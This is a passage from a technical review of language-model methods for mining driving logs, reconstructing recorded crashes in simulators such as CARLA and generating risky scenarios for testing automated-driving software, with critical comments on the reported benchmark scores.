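The first two lines collect all vehicles and the ego vehicle. The third keeps only the vehicles that are turning left and the times when they turn. The function `being_crossed_by` extends a line from the front of the ego vehicle and checks which turning vehicles cross it. On its own, it would return the ego vehicle, the vehicle being crossed. The wrapper `reverse_relationship` swaps the two so that the program returns the turning vehicle. The last line writes out that vehicle's track and times.

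This short program can go wrong in several ways without crashing. If the model swaps `ego` and `turning_left`, the program looks for left-turning vehicles whose path the ego vehicle crosses. The line ahead of the ego vehicle is 10 m long by default, so the program misses a car that crosses 15 m ahead unless the model changes the setting. The sentence also doesn't specify where the other vehicle comes from. In the recorded example, an oncoming driver turns before the ego vehicle can set off, but a car turning out of a side street could also match. Requiring the vehicle to be oncoming may exclude the correct match, because halfway through its turn the car is side-on to the ego vehicle and the relevant function classes it as perpendicular.

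The program also doesn't check for rain. None of the 28 functions deals with weather, and the prompt requires the model to write code even when the functions are inadequate. The program therefore returns matching turns in dry weather too.

### What the scores measure

The main score is HOTA-Temporal, a version of a standard measure for tracking several objects at once. At each of 19 levels of strictness α, the measure combines two accuracies:

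HOTA(α) = √(DetA(α) · AssA(α))

DetA, or detection accuracy, is the number of correct detections divided by the total of correct detections, misses and false alarms across all frames. AssA, or association accuracy, measures whether the system keeps following the same object. The final score is the average over all levels, usually given out of 100. HOTA-Temporal counts an object as correct only while it is doing what the query describes. Suppose a car turns right for 4 seconds of a 15-second log and a system returns the car's track for the whole log. Both accuracies are then 4/15, and the system scores about 27 even if it has located the car perfectly. Under HOTA-Track, a companion score that does not penalise wrong start and end times, the same output would score 100.

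In the 2025 results, returning every object in every log scored 13.3, even with the hand-checked tracks. Returning only objects of the right class, such as cars, scored 19.2 with automatic tracks. A method that compared the query with cropped images of each object scored 17.2, partly because a crop of one car doesn't show its movement or the other road users. RefProg scored 50.1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models the team tried.

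With the hand-checked tracks, RefProg scored 64.8, so tracking errors had lowered its score by about 15 points. The 35 points still missing must be due mostly to programs that did not match the query or to queries that the functions could not express. Code that runs is not necessarily correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest share of programs that ran, at 99.5%, yet it scored four points less than its successor.

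Chen and Greer (2025), in *Technical Report for Argoverse2 Scenario Mining Challenges on Iterative Error Correction*, addressed both problems. When a program crashed, they sent the error message back to the model and asked for a new version. If it still failed after five tries, they corrected the code by hand. They also added a short explanation of which object goes in which position of the spatial functions, since models often confused a car in front of a pedestrian with a pedestrian in front of a car. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two changes raised the score from 43.3 to 46.7 on the validation logs, the part of the data set aside for development. On the official test logs, the system scored 52.4, one point behind the winner of that year's competition.

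### Adding images and worked examples

In January 2026 the same researchers presented *SMc2f* (Chen and Greer, 2026), which searches the camera images before the program runs. It divides each log into overlapping three-second windows. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a text, compares frames from each window with the query, and the system keeps only the five best windows. It then finds the ten most similar queries in a collection of solved examples and adds them, with their working programs, to the language model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Finally, a small network that the team trained on matching pairs of descriptions and tracks rejects poor candidates.

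SMc2f scored 53.1 on the validation logs, against 40.2 for the team's run of RefProg. The image filter accounted for 8.1 points of the gain, the worked examples for 3.0 and the final matcher for 1.9. The improvement may be somewhat smaller than it appears, because the pair's 2025 report gave the same baseline 43.3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Filtering by image first may also miss events that only become apparent from movement, such as a car braking for no reason, and a later stage cannot recover a window that the filter has dropped.

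With Gemini 2.5 Pro, SMc2f took 24.4 seconds per query and log, compared with 42.7 seconds for the baseline. A log covers about 15 seconds of driving, so searching it still takes longer than recording it did. Some of that time is presumably spent writing the program, which a more efficient system would do only once per query. Even so, Davidson and colleagues considered their method too slow for practical use on large fleets.

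### The 2026 results and the errors that remain

Scores from the June 2026 competition are much lower. *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the full ranking, which includes RefProg and the 2025 winner, SM-Agent, as baselines.

| System | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| RefProg, original baseline | 50.1 | 26.3 |
| SM-Agent, 2025 winner | 53.4 | 23.3 |
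| AutoMine, third in 2026 | – | 36.4 |
| HYU_OASIS, 2026 winner | – | 38.5 |

The competitors' reports do not explain the drop. Both older systems lost about half their score or more, which suggests harder queries or stricter scoring rather than weaker software across the field. SMc2f has only a validation score from the earlier period, which does not show that it is better than the 2026 winner.

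*AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoMine, a system from the carmaker Xiaomi and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, and reports the effect of each addition separately. The team started from a single query to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 22.1 on the validation logs. Better functions raised the score by 7.4 points, more than any other change. The team rewrote existing functions to use several frames instead of one and added new ones for manoeuvres such as U-turns. They also added eleven functions that ask a vision-language model about things like the weather, the state of a traffic light or what someone is carrying. One of these could supply the rain condition missing from the left-turn query.

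Noisy tracks remain a problem. Automatic tracking loses objects, detects objects that aren't there, and sometimes assigns a car a new identity halfway through a turn. AutoMine reconnects broken tracks and uses a vision-language model to remove false detections. This added 4.9 points to HOTA-Track but only 1.9 to HOTA-Temporal, so it did more to recover whole tracks than to identify when an action began and ended.

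Ambiguous wording in queries causes errors that better tracking cannot fix. Passing a car may not be the same as overtaking it, and a stopped car may not be parked. AutoMine rewrites each query before generating code and forbids swapping such terms for each other, which added about one point. This rule preserves the original wording but cannot determine what the query's writer meant.

AutoMine also runs each program on a sample of logs and gives the language model a summary of the results, such as the types of object returned and the share of logs with no match. The model can then correct errors such as a reversed relation or a threshold that excludes everything. This feedback added 2.5 points. It is harder to interpret for rare events, because a correct program should find nothing in most logs. If the model treats empty results as a sign that the program is too strict, it could loosen a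 good program until it returns ordinary traffic.

Some facts are visible only in the images, and checking them adds another source of error. AutoMine uses a single front-facing image to identify the weather, which is reasonable for a 15-second log. Deng and colleagues used a vision-language model to check, after the search, whether the event had happened, and discarded results that failed. Such a check can remove false alarms but cannot find events that the program missed. Their system, in which a coding agent wrote the programs and a second session reviewed them, scored 27.9, less than two points above RefProg.

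These scores are also a poor guide to how well a system would search a real fleet's logs, where the target is far rarer than in the benchmark. AutoMine had the competition's best timestamp balanced accuracy, 77.2%. This metric averages the share of relevant moments that a system finds and the share of irrelevant ones that it rejects. Suppose both shares are 77% and the event occupies 0.03% of the footage, as in Waymo's selection. Of a million moments, 300 would be relevant, and the system would find 231 of them along with about 230,000 false alarms. Only about one result in a thousand would be correct. The false-alarm rate may well be lower for an unusual query, but a search of this quality would still need a strong second filter or a lot of human review.

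### Risky events with written explanations

K-Risk, released in July 2026, uses a language model after the search, to explain why an event was dangerous. *A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20 public sources from Europe, China and the United States, six with human drivers and fourteen with automated vehicles. Three rule-based filters extracted 31,398 events. highD alone supplied 8,807 of them, while the automated vehicles, which drove more smoothly, contributed 2,570 in total.

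The first filter gives each frame a risk score. It predicts the ego vehicle's path from its steering and assigns risk to a band along that path, with the highest values near the vehicle. It then multiplies the risk at each point by a weight for any road user there, with higher weights for pedestrians, cyclists and heavy vehicles than for cars, and adds up the results. A similar calculation covers vehicles behind the ego vehicle. The filter keeps only the top 10% of frames from each source, so calm and dangerous sources contribute the same share of their frames.

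The second filter requires a sudden manoeuvre that increases risk. Acceleration or braking must exceed 3 m/s². For a lane change, the sideways speed must reach 75% of the average for lane changes in the same data source, which most ordinary lane changes probably do. The manoeuvre increases risk if, for example, it cuts time-to-collision below 5 seconds or following time below 2 seconds. The following-time threshold is not very demanding, since the Intelligent Driver Model often uses 1.5 seconds for normal driving (section 1). The third filter projects all paths two seconds ahead and checks whether any overlap.

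Events with a projected overlap or a time-to-collision below 2 seconds count as extreme, and there are 1,036 of them. Among the events with human drivers, 76.8% are moderate. K-Risk therefore consists mainly of moderately risky traffic events, with a small number of near misses. The filters select for danger but do not test whether an event is unusual.

Each K-Risk record covers the three seconds before the most dangerous frame and the two seconds after it. It consists of a table of movements, a structured file with the risk grade and each vehicle's role, and a text description that software fills in from the measurements. Unlike scenario.center, K-Risk keeps each source's original column names, so anyone who combines the sources has to match the columns first.

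A language model also wrote risk analyses for some of the extreme events. In one example from a Chinese expressway, the ego vehicle is moving at 7.08 m/s, the car ahead has almost stopped, and the time-to-collision is 1.6 seconds. The model uses the text description and a list of automatic warnings to identify that a vehicle alongside blocks the left lane and that there is no lane to the right. It rules out keeping the same speed and selects braking from five permitted actions.

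The choice is sensible, but the event is less extreme than its grade suggests. The driver could avoid contact by braking immediately at 2.2 m/s². The grade, like time-to-collision (section 1), doesn't reflect how hard the driver has to brake.

Experts checked whether the analyses were factually accurate, fit the scene and recommended a valid action. The team used their comments to correct unclear descriptions and improve the prompt. This makes gross errors less likely, but the model's only input was the recorded movements and the warnings. It could explain why a stopped car ahead was dangerous, but not why the car had stopped. A generator that uses the record as a seed would have to invent that cause.

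Huang and colleagues also had a language model choose an action in 262 extreme events, 14 of which had ended in a collision when a human was driving. A simulator moved all the vehicles forward for two seconds with constant acceleration and steering, then checked whether any overlapped. The model's choices led to 12 collisions. The number fell to 7 after feedback on its failures and to 5 after another round. The model was retrying events whose outcomes it had already learned, so the improvement shows that it could use the feedback, but not that it would handle new events better. The comparison with the human drivers is also loose, because the traffic around them could react and they had to avoid a collision for longer than two seconds.

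## Reconstructing recorded crashes in simulation

A crash report has no recorded vehicle paths to replay, so software has to extract the facts from the report, rebuild the road, and infer where each vehicle started and how fast it was going. It then runs the simulation and compares the result with the report. Language models do most of the extraction, and in some systems they also fill in the missing starting positions.

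### One crash, step by step

Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, illustrate the process with case 128697 from CIREN, a US database of injury crashes. On a cloudy day, a Volkswagen Beetle was travelling west and a Chevrolet Monte Carlo east on a dry road with one lane in each direction. The Monte Carlo's driver reportedly fell asleep and drifted across the centre line, and the fronts of the two cars collided off-centre. The Beetle spun about 170 degrees and came to rest beside the road. A helicopter took its driver to a trauma centre.

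A language model reads the summary and the accompanying sketch and fills in a short record. In the format that Safa and colleagues use, it would look roughly like this:

```
Environment:    cloudy, daytime
Road network:   straight, 2 ways, 2 lanes, broken line
Ego vehicle:    car, go forward
Other vehicle:  car, cross centre line, in front of ego, opposite_direction
Rule violated:  driving on the wrong side of the road
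```

The broken line presumably comes from the sketch, since the summary mentions only a centre line. The format has no field for a driver's condition, so it already leaves out the cause of the crash.

This pipeline picks a straight stretch of road in one of CARLA's ready-made towns. Other systems draw a new road or download a map of the real one.

Starting states are harder to reconstruct because the summary contains no speeds or distances. When a report omits the speed, the pipeline assumes 10 m/s, about 22 mph, and can vary it between 8 and 12 m/s from run to run. Its example range for the starting distance is 15 to 20 m. If that is each car's distance from the point of impact, the approach lasts between 1.3 and 2.5 seconds.

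The default speed is probably too low for this crash, given the spin and the helicopter. Speed also determines how hard the test is. If the Monte Carlo starts to drift when the cars are 40 m apart and each is travelling at 10 m/s, the Beetle's driver has 2 seconds to react. At 20 m/s each, the driver has 1 second. A driving system could pass the first version and fail the second, and the summary doesn't show which is closer to what happened.

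After running the simulation, Safa and colleagues compared it with the report by eye and found that the road layout, weather, vehicle positions and type of collision matched. They do not list where the cars came to rest, although investigators could observe this directly and recorded it in some detail.

The re-enactment becomes a test when the driving system controls one car and the other follows its computed path. If the system drives the Beetle, it has to deal with an oncoming car in its own lane. If it drives the Monte Carlo, it keeps to its lane and there is no crash. Some research groups make every vehicle the ego vehicle in turn, so some of their tests probably contain no hazard.

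### How accurately software reads the reports

AC3R, which Alessio Gambi and colleagues presented in 2019, extracted facts with language-processing rules and a fixed set of traffic concepts. In *SoVAR*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2024) replaced the rules with GPT-4, using prompts that define each attribute and warn of likely mistakes. They labelled 150 reports from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, by hand and tested both systems on them. In *AccidentSim*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama model a few solved examples and compared the results with both earlier systems.

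| Attribute read correctly (%) | AccidentSim | SoVAR | GPT-4 without SoVAR's prompts | AC3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of road users | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Speed limit | 100 | 100 | 91 | 83 |
| Type of location | 98 | 96 | 95 | 79 |
| Number of lanes | 98 | 93 | 76 | 71 |
| Driving actions | 93 | 76 | 55 | 44 |
| Crash type | 88 | 91 | 90 | 12 |
| Lighting | – | 93 | 81 | 76 |
| Direction of travel | – | 92 | 91 | 39 |
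| Weather | – | 77 | 69 | 55 |
| Starting lane | – | 77 | 73 | 25 |

Driving actions are difficult to extract because crash reports often imply them. A report may mention only that a car crossed the double yellow line, so the software has to infer that it was driving against traffic. Reports also mention actions that drivers intended but couldn't complete because of the crash, such as a right turn. SoVAR prompts the model to leave these out.

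Starting lanes matter as much as actions, since a car in the wrong lane may never meet the other car. Zhang and colleagues give no figures for starting lanes, so AccidentSim may not have solved this problem.

The weather score is surprisingly low for such a simple detail. Two later systems, both described below, scored 100% on weather and time of day with CIREN reports. The difference may be partly because their formats allow "not mentioned" as an answer. The SoVAR team also used a different NHTSA database.

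AccidentSim's lead is also less certain than it looks in the table. Its figures for the older systems are identical to those in the 2024 SoVAR paper, so Zhang and colleagues apparently copied them instead of running the systems again. The comparison is fair only if AccidentSim was tested on the same 150 reports or equally difficult ones. On a sample of that size, the gap in crash type is four reports.

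A reconstruction needs all the main facts to be right. If errors were independent, AccidentSim would extract all six of its attributes correctly from about 79% of reports, and SoVAR from about 62%. Errors probably cluster in badly written reports, which would make the true shares somewhat higher.

### Computing paths that lead to the crash

AC3R used fixed formulas for the vehicles' paths, which caused problems whenever the simulated road differed from the real one. For example, a left turn that ends in the correct lane of a narrow road can end in the oncoming lane of a road twice as wide. SoVAR instead computes new paths for each road. It searches the simulator's map for roads of the right type with enough lanes, and passes the facts of the crash to a constraint solver as a set of conditions.

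Some of the conditions keep the vehicles in permitted lanes and give a turn the right shape. Two more produce the crash. The vehicles' final positions must coincide inside the area where their paths overlap, and they must arrive together:

final position of A = final position of B

travel time of A = travel time of B

For the Beetle crash, the solver might start the Beetle 60 m from the meeting point at 15 m/s, so that it arrives after 4 seconds. The Monte Carlo, travelling at 20 m/s, would then have to start 80 m away. Starting the Beetle at 45 m and the Monte Carlo at 60 m would work equally well, since both would arrive after 3 seconds. The solver's crash is therefore only one of many that are consistent with the report.

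Guo and colleagues took 50 reports for each of three road types and rebuilt every crash on three different roads. They counted a reconstruction as successful if the vehicles did not cross any lines illegally and collided at the reported angle. SoVAR succeeded in 93% of attempts at intersections, 82% on straight roads and 73% at T-junctions. Most failures produced the wrong type of collision. AC3R never succeeded, because none of the roads had the dimensions its formulas assumed.

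These rates apply to paths computed from correctly read actions. SoVAR's overall success rate was 83%, but it read driving actions correctly 76% of the time, so its success rate from raw text to simulated crash may be nearer 63%. AccidentSim, measured the same way, reached 95%, 90% and 76% on the three road types.

AccidentSim also covers what happens after the impact. Zhang and colleagues simulated reported crashes in CARLA and trained a language model on the resulting paths, so that it could predict how the cars move after a collision without running the simulator. In four types of crash, the model's average error over the first three seconds was between 0.9 and 1.7 m. It was more accurate than a physics-based method in three of the four, but not in left turns across oncoming traffic. But the reference paths came from CARLA, so the test measures agreement with the simulator. Recorded resting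 positions like those in the Beetle report would be a better check.

Guo and colleagues tested Apollo, Baidu's driving software, on crashes reconstructed from 200 reports to see whether they would reveal faults. Apollo collided 25 times, compared with 4 times when the other vehicles followed random but reasonable paths. In some cases it turned without giving way, or failed to slow for a car pulling out of a parking area. Other collisions began when another driver broke the rules, for instance by driving on the wrong side of the road. The team sent Apollo the exact positions of the other vehicles, so these tests could not reveal perception faults.

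### A layer between the text and the simulator

When a language model writes a simulation program directly from a report, the program often contains syntax errors, contradictions or details that the report does not support. Safa and colleagues therefore restrict the model to filling in a form. Their format, Extended Scenic, is a structured record with a formal grammar. Most fields have a list of suggested values, such as "straight", "curve", "intersection" and "T-intersection" for the road.

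Errors become less likely because the model makes a series of small choices instead of writing a long program, so it has less syntax to get wrong. It also doesn't have to produce coordinates, because the prompt tells it to leave out trajectories and describe each vehicle's position relative to other things. People can also check a completed form against the report line by line, which is much harder with code.

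The pipeline has the model do a similar check itself. The model compares each field with the summary, the sketch and the relevant traffic rules, and corrects any value they do not support. This check may miss mistakes from misreading the sketch, since the same model could misread it again.

Ordinary software then converts the form into a Scenic program. It selects a template for one of the four road types and a matching CARLA map, sets the clock to noon for daytime or 22:00 for night, and replaces numbers such as speeds with ranges. Because engineers wrote the templates, the programs are valid Scenic code. However, the conversion loses detail, since a crash at dawn is simulated at noon and every two-lane curve uses the same small-town map.

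Missing facts are a more serious problem. If the relation between the two vehicles is missing, the converter assumes they were travelling in opposite directions, which Safa and colleagues describe as the highest-risk configuration. An incomplete report of a rear-end collision could become a head-on crash. That may be acceptable for a stress test, but the simulation would no longer reconstruct the recorded crash.

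Safa and colleagues compared the forms with hand-written ones for 50 CIREN cases. The model, GPT-4o mini, made no errors in the environment or the road network, and scored 97% or 98% on the vehicles and on the traffic rules broken. Its errors came mainly from vague legal wording and sketches with ambiguous arrows. The scores are high partly because the form records categories rather than speeds or positions. With 50 cases, a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

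They then generated 2,000 variations of each scenario, changing speeds, positions and conditions while keeping the basic geometry of the crash. Two assessors rated 20 representative samples. In the best groups, one on straight roads and one at intersections, more than 80% of ratings were full matches. For T-intersections, almost 90% were full or near matches.

To test Autoware, an open-source driving system, the team ran the scenarios in CARLA while a monitor checked 11 Californian traffic rules. They give violation counts for six scenarios:

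| Scenario | Expected violations | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight road 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Intersection 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Intersection 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| T-intersection | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Curve | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The violations included crossing into the oncoming lane, running red lights and failing to give way. Safa and colleagues report that the variations consistently produced the intended violations, but they don't say in what share of the 2,000 runs this happened.

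It is also hard to tell how many of these were Autoware's fault. In the T-intersection scenario, for instance, the original car's brakes had failed, so the reconstruction forced a vehicle into the junction. A violation imposed by the scenario shows that the reconstruction works, but it isn't evidence of a fault in the driving software. The team adds that some runs exposed Autoware failures the assessors had not expected, including some at the control level. Those would be more useful to Autoware's developers, but the paper doesn't include a count of them.

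Safa and colleagues also did not run their pipeline without the middle layer. The nearest comparison is in *CrashAgent* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which tested a similar design on 50 NHTSA reports. When a vision-language model wrote the OpenSCENARIO files directly, only 8% of the simulations contained a crash. In CrashAgent, the model chooses from 42 predefined scenario elements and leaves the numbers blank. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates, then searches for values that bring the colliding vehicles together, keep the others apart and preserve the order of events. This method produced a crash in 92% of simulations.

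Much of that gain must come from the search, which aims for a collision. A better measure of accuracy is how often the vehicles start in the right positions relative to each other, which rose from under 20% to over 60%. A scenario can therefore end in a crash and still begin with the vehicles in the wrong positions.

CrashAgent's results also show how hard sketches are to read. The system divides each sketch into smaller images of single roads, lanes or vehicles, asks the model about each one and combines the answers. On 100 real reports, the full system rebuilt the road with the correct lane counts 50% of the time, compared with 41% for the model alone. This test is stricter than the one on which AccidentSim scored 98%, because it requires the correct number of lanes on each side of the road rather than only the correct total. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer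 ones probably read sketches better.

### TRACE: real roads and an acceptance test

Unlike these systems, *TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) uses the road where the crash happened. It takes the crash's coordinates and downloads the surrounding roads from OpenStreetMap, a free public map. Its reports come from NHTSA's records of fatal crashes, which are mostly coded fields, 1,000 to 1,500 per crash. TRACE accepts a report only if it contains the coordinates, the type of road and each vehicle's movement before the crash.

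Software converts the map into a format CARLA can read and checks that the distances between five sample points have stayed the same. It also merges lane segments, because CARLA normally prevents vehicles from crossing solid lines or driving against traffic. Without this change, the simulator could not reproduce many head-on crashes.

TRACE then gives a language model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the possible road segments and the reported speeds, angles and sequence of events. The model works backwards from the impact to a starting position for each vehicle. If a vehicle is off the road or facing the wrong way, the software returns the error to the model for another attempt. Salsabil and Elbaum argue that a model trained on so much text can fill gaps in a sequence of events. They do not compare it with a simple calculation, such as moving each car back along its lane for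 three seconds at the reported speed. That would probably work for two cars going straight but be less useful for a car that had turned out of a side road.

After the simulation, TRACE applies an acceptance test with three conditions:

- The crash happens within 5 m of the reported location.
- Each vehicle's point of impact is within two clock positions of the reported one, where 12 is the front of the vehicle and 6 the rear.
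- Each vehicle's movement matches the report: turning left, turning right or going straight.

Of 100 randomly chosen reports, 52 were successfully reconstructed. Thirty-five never reached the simulation stage. CARLA's map converter flattens roads, which ruled out 17 sites with overpasses or other changes in height. Another 10 reports were incomplete, and 8 had inconsistent locations. Of the 65 crashes with a usable map, 13 did not produce a collision in simulation, a success rate of 80% for this group.

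An explicit test is better than judging by eye, and other groups can apply it in the same way, but this one is fairly loose. Two clock positions equal 60 degrees in either direction, so a car hit squarely on the front would still pass if the simulated impact were at 10 or 2 o'clock. Salsabil and Elbaum chose wide margins because drivers may have swerved at the last moment without anyone recording it. But 5 m is wider than a lane. If the simulated Beetle and Monte Carlo collided in the eastbound lane instead of the westbound one, the simulation could meet all three conditions even though the wrong driver had crossed the centre line. The test also has no condition for speed or braking.

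Salsabil and Elbaum offer the 52 crashes as a benchmark for driving systems, but they have not published results for any system, so TRACE has not yet revealed a fault in one. The benchmark covers only two-vehicle crashes, without pedestrians or cyclists. It includes 23 head-on collisions and 19 at an angle, but only 3 rear-end collisions.

### The earlier system called TRACE

An unrelated system from 2025 has the same name. *From Accidents to Insights* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to read summaries and sketches from 50 CIREN reports. A customised version of ChatGPT, given five solved cases and real vehicle paths from nuScenes as reference material, then produced a short list of points for each vehicle to drive through. Safa and colleagues' pipeline also comes from Macquarie University in Sydney, and the two papers share one author.

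Luo and colleagues did test driving software. They report 290 scenarios and 127 collisions, but the 290 are much the same set of crashes run with three different systems:

| Driving system and simulator | Scenarios | Collisions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model, MetaDrive | 96 | 30 | 31% |
| Neural network trained by trial and error, MetaDrive | 96 | 13 | 14% |
| Built-in automatic driver, BeamNG | 98 | 84 | 86% |

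The collision rate evidently depends on the driver and simulator at least as much as on the crash reports. Luo and colleagues count every collision as a bug, so their bug count includes any crash that a careful driver could not have avoided.

The system read the weather, time of day and vehicle types without error but scored only 88% on road data, mainly because it misjudged lengths. In one case, it used the trucks in the sketch to judge scale and estimated a road's length at 120 m, while the human assessors put it at 65 m. People who rated 40 of the collision scenarios mostly agreed with each other. The team used one rater's scores as a reference, and by those scores 77.5% of the scenarios mostly or fully matched the original crash.

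### Reports about automated vehicles

The systems above learn from human drivers' crashes, while *Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses reports that companies testing automated vehicles must file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The researchers collected 387 reports from 2019 to April 2024, removed rear-end collisions and grouped the remaining 180 by structure. After they discarded very simple cases, 33 distinct scenarios remained.

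The DeepSeek language model correctly identified the number and type of other road users about 97% of the time, their positions 88% of the time, and their sequence of actions 90% of the time. The team corrected the model's mistakes by hand before generating OpenSCENARIO files. All 33 files ran, and 31 matched the reports. In the remaining two, the other vehicles acted at the wrong moment. When a report gives no speed, Txt2Sce assigns a default of 6 m/s for a car and 3 m/s for a bicycle, so some timing errors are to be expected.

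Ji and colleagues then altered the scenarios to create thousands of events that had not happened, and ran 1,832 of them with Autoware. They recorded 1,788 unexpected behaviours. Nearly two-thirds were abrupt or jerky movements, and 179 were collisions. The most convincing results are the faults they traced to particular parts of the software. In one, Autoware's control modules could start before they had a destination and then wait indefinitely, so the car never moved. In another, Autoware combined strong acceleration with a sharp steering angle on a wet road, and the front wheels lost their grip. Neither fault has much to do with the original crashes, which suggests that reconstructed scenarios can be useful starting points even when their details are uncertain.

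### The missing seconds before impact

Investigators arrive after the crash and can document the damage, the road and where the vehicles stopped, but they rarely know what each driver did in the last few seconds before it. All these systems therefore have to fill in those actions with a default speed, a solver, a genetic search or a language model's guess. This is a limitation because a driving system's chance of avoiding the crash depends heavily on what happens in those seconds.

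SoVAR's published constraints, for example, hold each vehicle's speed constant and within the speed limit, so nobody brakes before the collision and nobody speeds. Real drivers usually try to stop. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined reconstructed paths from crashes in a large US study of everyday driving and found that vehicles braked harder and harder as the impact approached. In two existing generators the paper tested, vehicles mostly accelerated into the conflict. Those generators do not start from crash reports, but a reconstruction without braking could be similarly unrealistic. A car that never slows down reaches the ego vehicle sooner and hits it harder than a real one would.

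Running many variations, as Safa and colleagues do, makes a test less dependent on a single guess, but choosing the range still involves guesswork. If the simulated speeds only range from 8 to 12 m/s, no number of runs will include a Monte Carlo travelling at 20 m/s.

Peng and colleagues note that only a small part of the available crash data contains complete and consistent paths, too little to train a general crash generator. They instead use these few records as a reference library. For each new traffic scene, their software finds a similar real crash and reuses the timing of the drivers' reactions.

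## Writing new risky events from retrieved records

A generator can also create a crash scenario for a street where nobody has recorded a crash. It retrieves records of crashes from similar places and prompts a language model to adapt them to the new street. This is retrieval-augmented generation (section 3), with crash records in place of solved queries. Unlike a reconstruction, the new event can't be compared with a real crash, so researchers have mostly judged these generators by how often the ego vehicle crashes.

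### From a photograph to a simulated street

In *Any2Critical*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, Huang, Chen and colleagues start from single images of everyday traffic. They collected 200 images, of which 67 show straight roads, 63 T-junctions, 44 crossroads and 26 roundabouts. A vision-language model extracts the road shape, number of lanes and speed limit from each image.

Such models can get exact positions wrong, so other software locates the vehicles. It first warps the image into a view from above. Grounding DINO, an object detector, then draws a box around each vehicle, and SAM, a model that outlines objects, marks the lanes. A language model combines these results with the general description and sets up a matching street in the MetaDrive simulator.

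The lane count was correct 98% of the time, the vehicles 80%, and the road shape 78%. The road shape result is weak because there were only four shapes to choose from, and it would put about 44 of the 200 streets in the wrong category. These errors carry over into the next step, which looks for crashes on similar roads. A still image also doesn't show how fast anyone is moving, so the software has to assume plausible speeds.

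### Choosing the crash records

The crashes come from NHTSA-5K, a database of more than 5,000 entries that the team built from the US regulator's crash reports. A language model reduced each report to five fields: the lane structure, the type of collision, the highest speed, the vehicles' relative positions and a summary of what the drivers did. The team sorted the crashes into eight types, such as rear-end, head-on, lane-change and U-turn collisions.

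Any2Critical then chooses one vehicle in the photographed scene as the ego vehicle. It takes the one with the smallest total distance to all the others, which tends to be in the thick of the traffic. Next it compares the scene with every record:

similarity = w₁ · δ(lanes) + w₂ · δ(speed) + w₃ · δ(position)

Each δ measures how closely one field of the record matches the scene. For fields encoded as vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning), δ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. The weights w determine how much each field counts, and the team chose them by experiment.

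Suppose the image shows a slow, straight road with another car diagonally ahead of the ego vehicle. With illustrative weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, three records might score as follows:

| Record | Lanes | Speed | Position | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-change crash on a fast, straight road | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Rear-end crash on a slow, straight road | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
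| Left-turn crash at a crossroads | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

A threshold of 0.6 excludes the left-turn crash. The lane-change crash ranks first, even though it happened at a much higher speed, because its lanes and position match well. The language model may then have to adapt a motorway crash to a residential street.

Any2Critical groups the remaining records by collision type. It keeps the three most frequent types and, within each, the three records most similar to the scene. Suppose 400 records remain, of which 180 are rear-end crashes, 110 lane-change crashes, 60 left-turn crashes, 35 head-on crashes and 15 U-turn crashes. The language model would receive three records of each of the first three types and no U-turn crashes, even if one of the 15 matched the scene better than any of the nine chosen records.

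The team presents this ranking as a way to cover both common crashes and rare, critical ones, but it favors the common ones. The ranking counts crash types after the similarity filter, so a type that is rare nationally can still reach the top three on a road where it is typical, as may happen with head-on crashes on narrow country roads. But it still drops the types that are unusual for a given street, which a search for corner cases should keep. An easy fix would be to reserve one of the three places for a type drawn at random from further down the list.

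The 954 scenarios in the finished collection are unevenly spread across collision types, as one would expect. More than half are rear-end collisions (318) or lane-change collisions (193). Only 39 are U-turn collisions, 34 are head-on collisions and 32 are collisions between passing vehicles. Another 121 are of unknown type, and these could be the most original scenarios in the set or just hard to classify.

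### Repair until the cars collide

A language model receives the scene and the chosen records, picks one vehicle as the hazard, and sets a position, a speed and a mode of action for every vehicle. MetaDrive then runs the scenario. If there is no crash, the software returns the paths of the ego vehicle and the hazardous vehicle to the model, which changes the hazardous vehicle's behaviour to make a collision more likely. This repeats until the vehicles collide, and the software then saves the scenario.

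Eleven rules should keep the crash believable. The team sorted them into four groups:

- Driving behaviour: no random actions without a purpose, and no pointless repetition.
- The collision: a sensible choice of target, a chain of causes from intention to impact, and no driving through obstacles.
- Perception and timing: no acting on knowledge of the future, some short-term anticipation, and smooth changes of speed and direction.
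- Traffic: basic traffic law, a minimum safe distance, and behaviour that other drivers would expect.

Each scenario gets a score:

score = Σ αᵣ · Iᵣ

Here Iᵣ is 1 if the scenario satisfies rule r and 0 if it does not, and αᵣ is that rule's weight. Rules about physics and safety usually weigh more than minor traffic regulations. A scenario that scores below a set threshold goes back to the language model for revision.

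Because the score is a sum, a scenario can break some rules and still pass. If every rule had a weight of 1 and the threshold were 9, it could break any two. Some violations have to be allowed, since a hazardous driver who always gave way and kept a safe distance could hardly cause a crash. But depending on the weights, a scenario that breaks a more basic rule could also pass.

The repair loop is also hard to reconcile with the rule against knowing the future. After each failed attempt, the model receives the ego vehicle's whole path, so it can put the other car where the ego vehicle is about to be. The timing then depends on foresight that no real driver has, even though each movement may look natural on its own.

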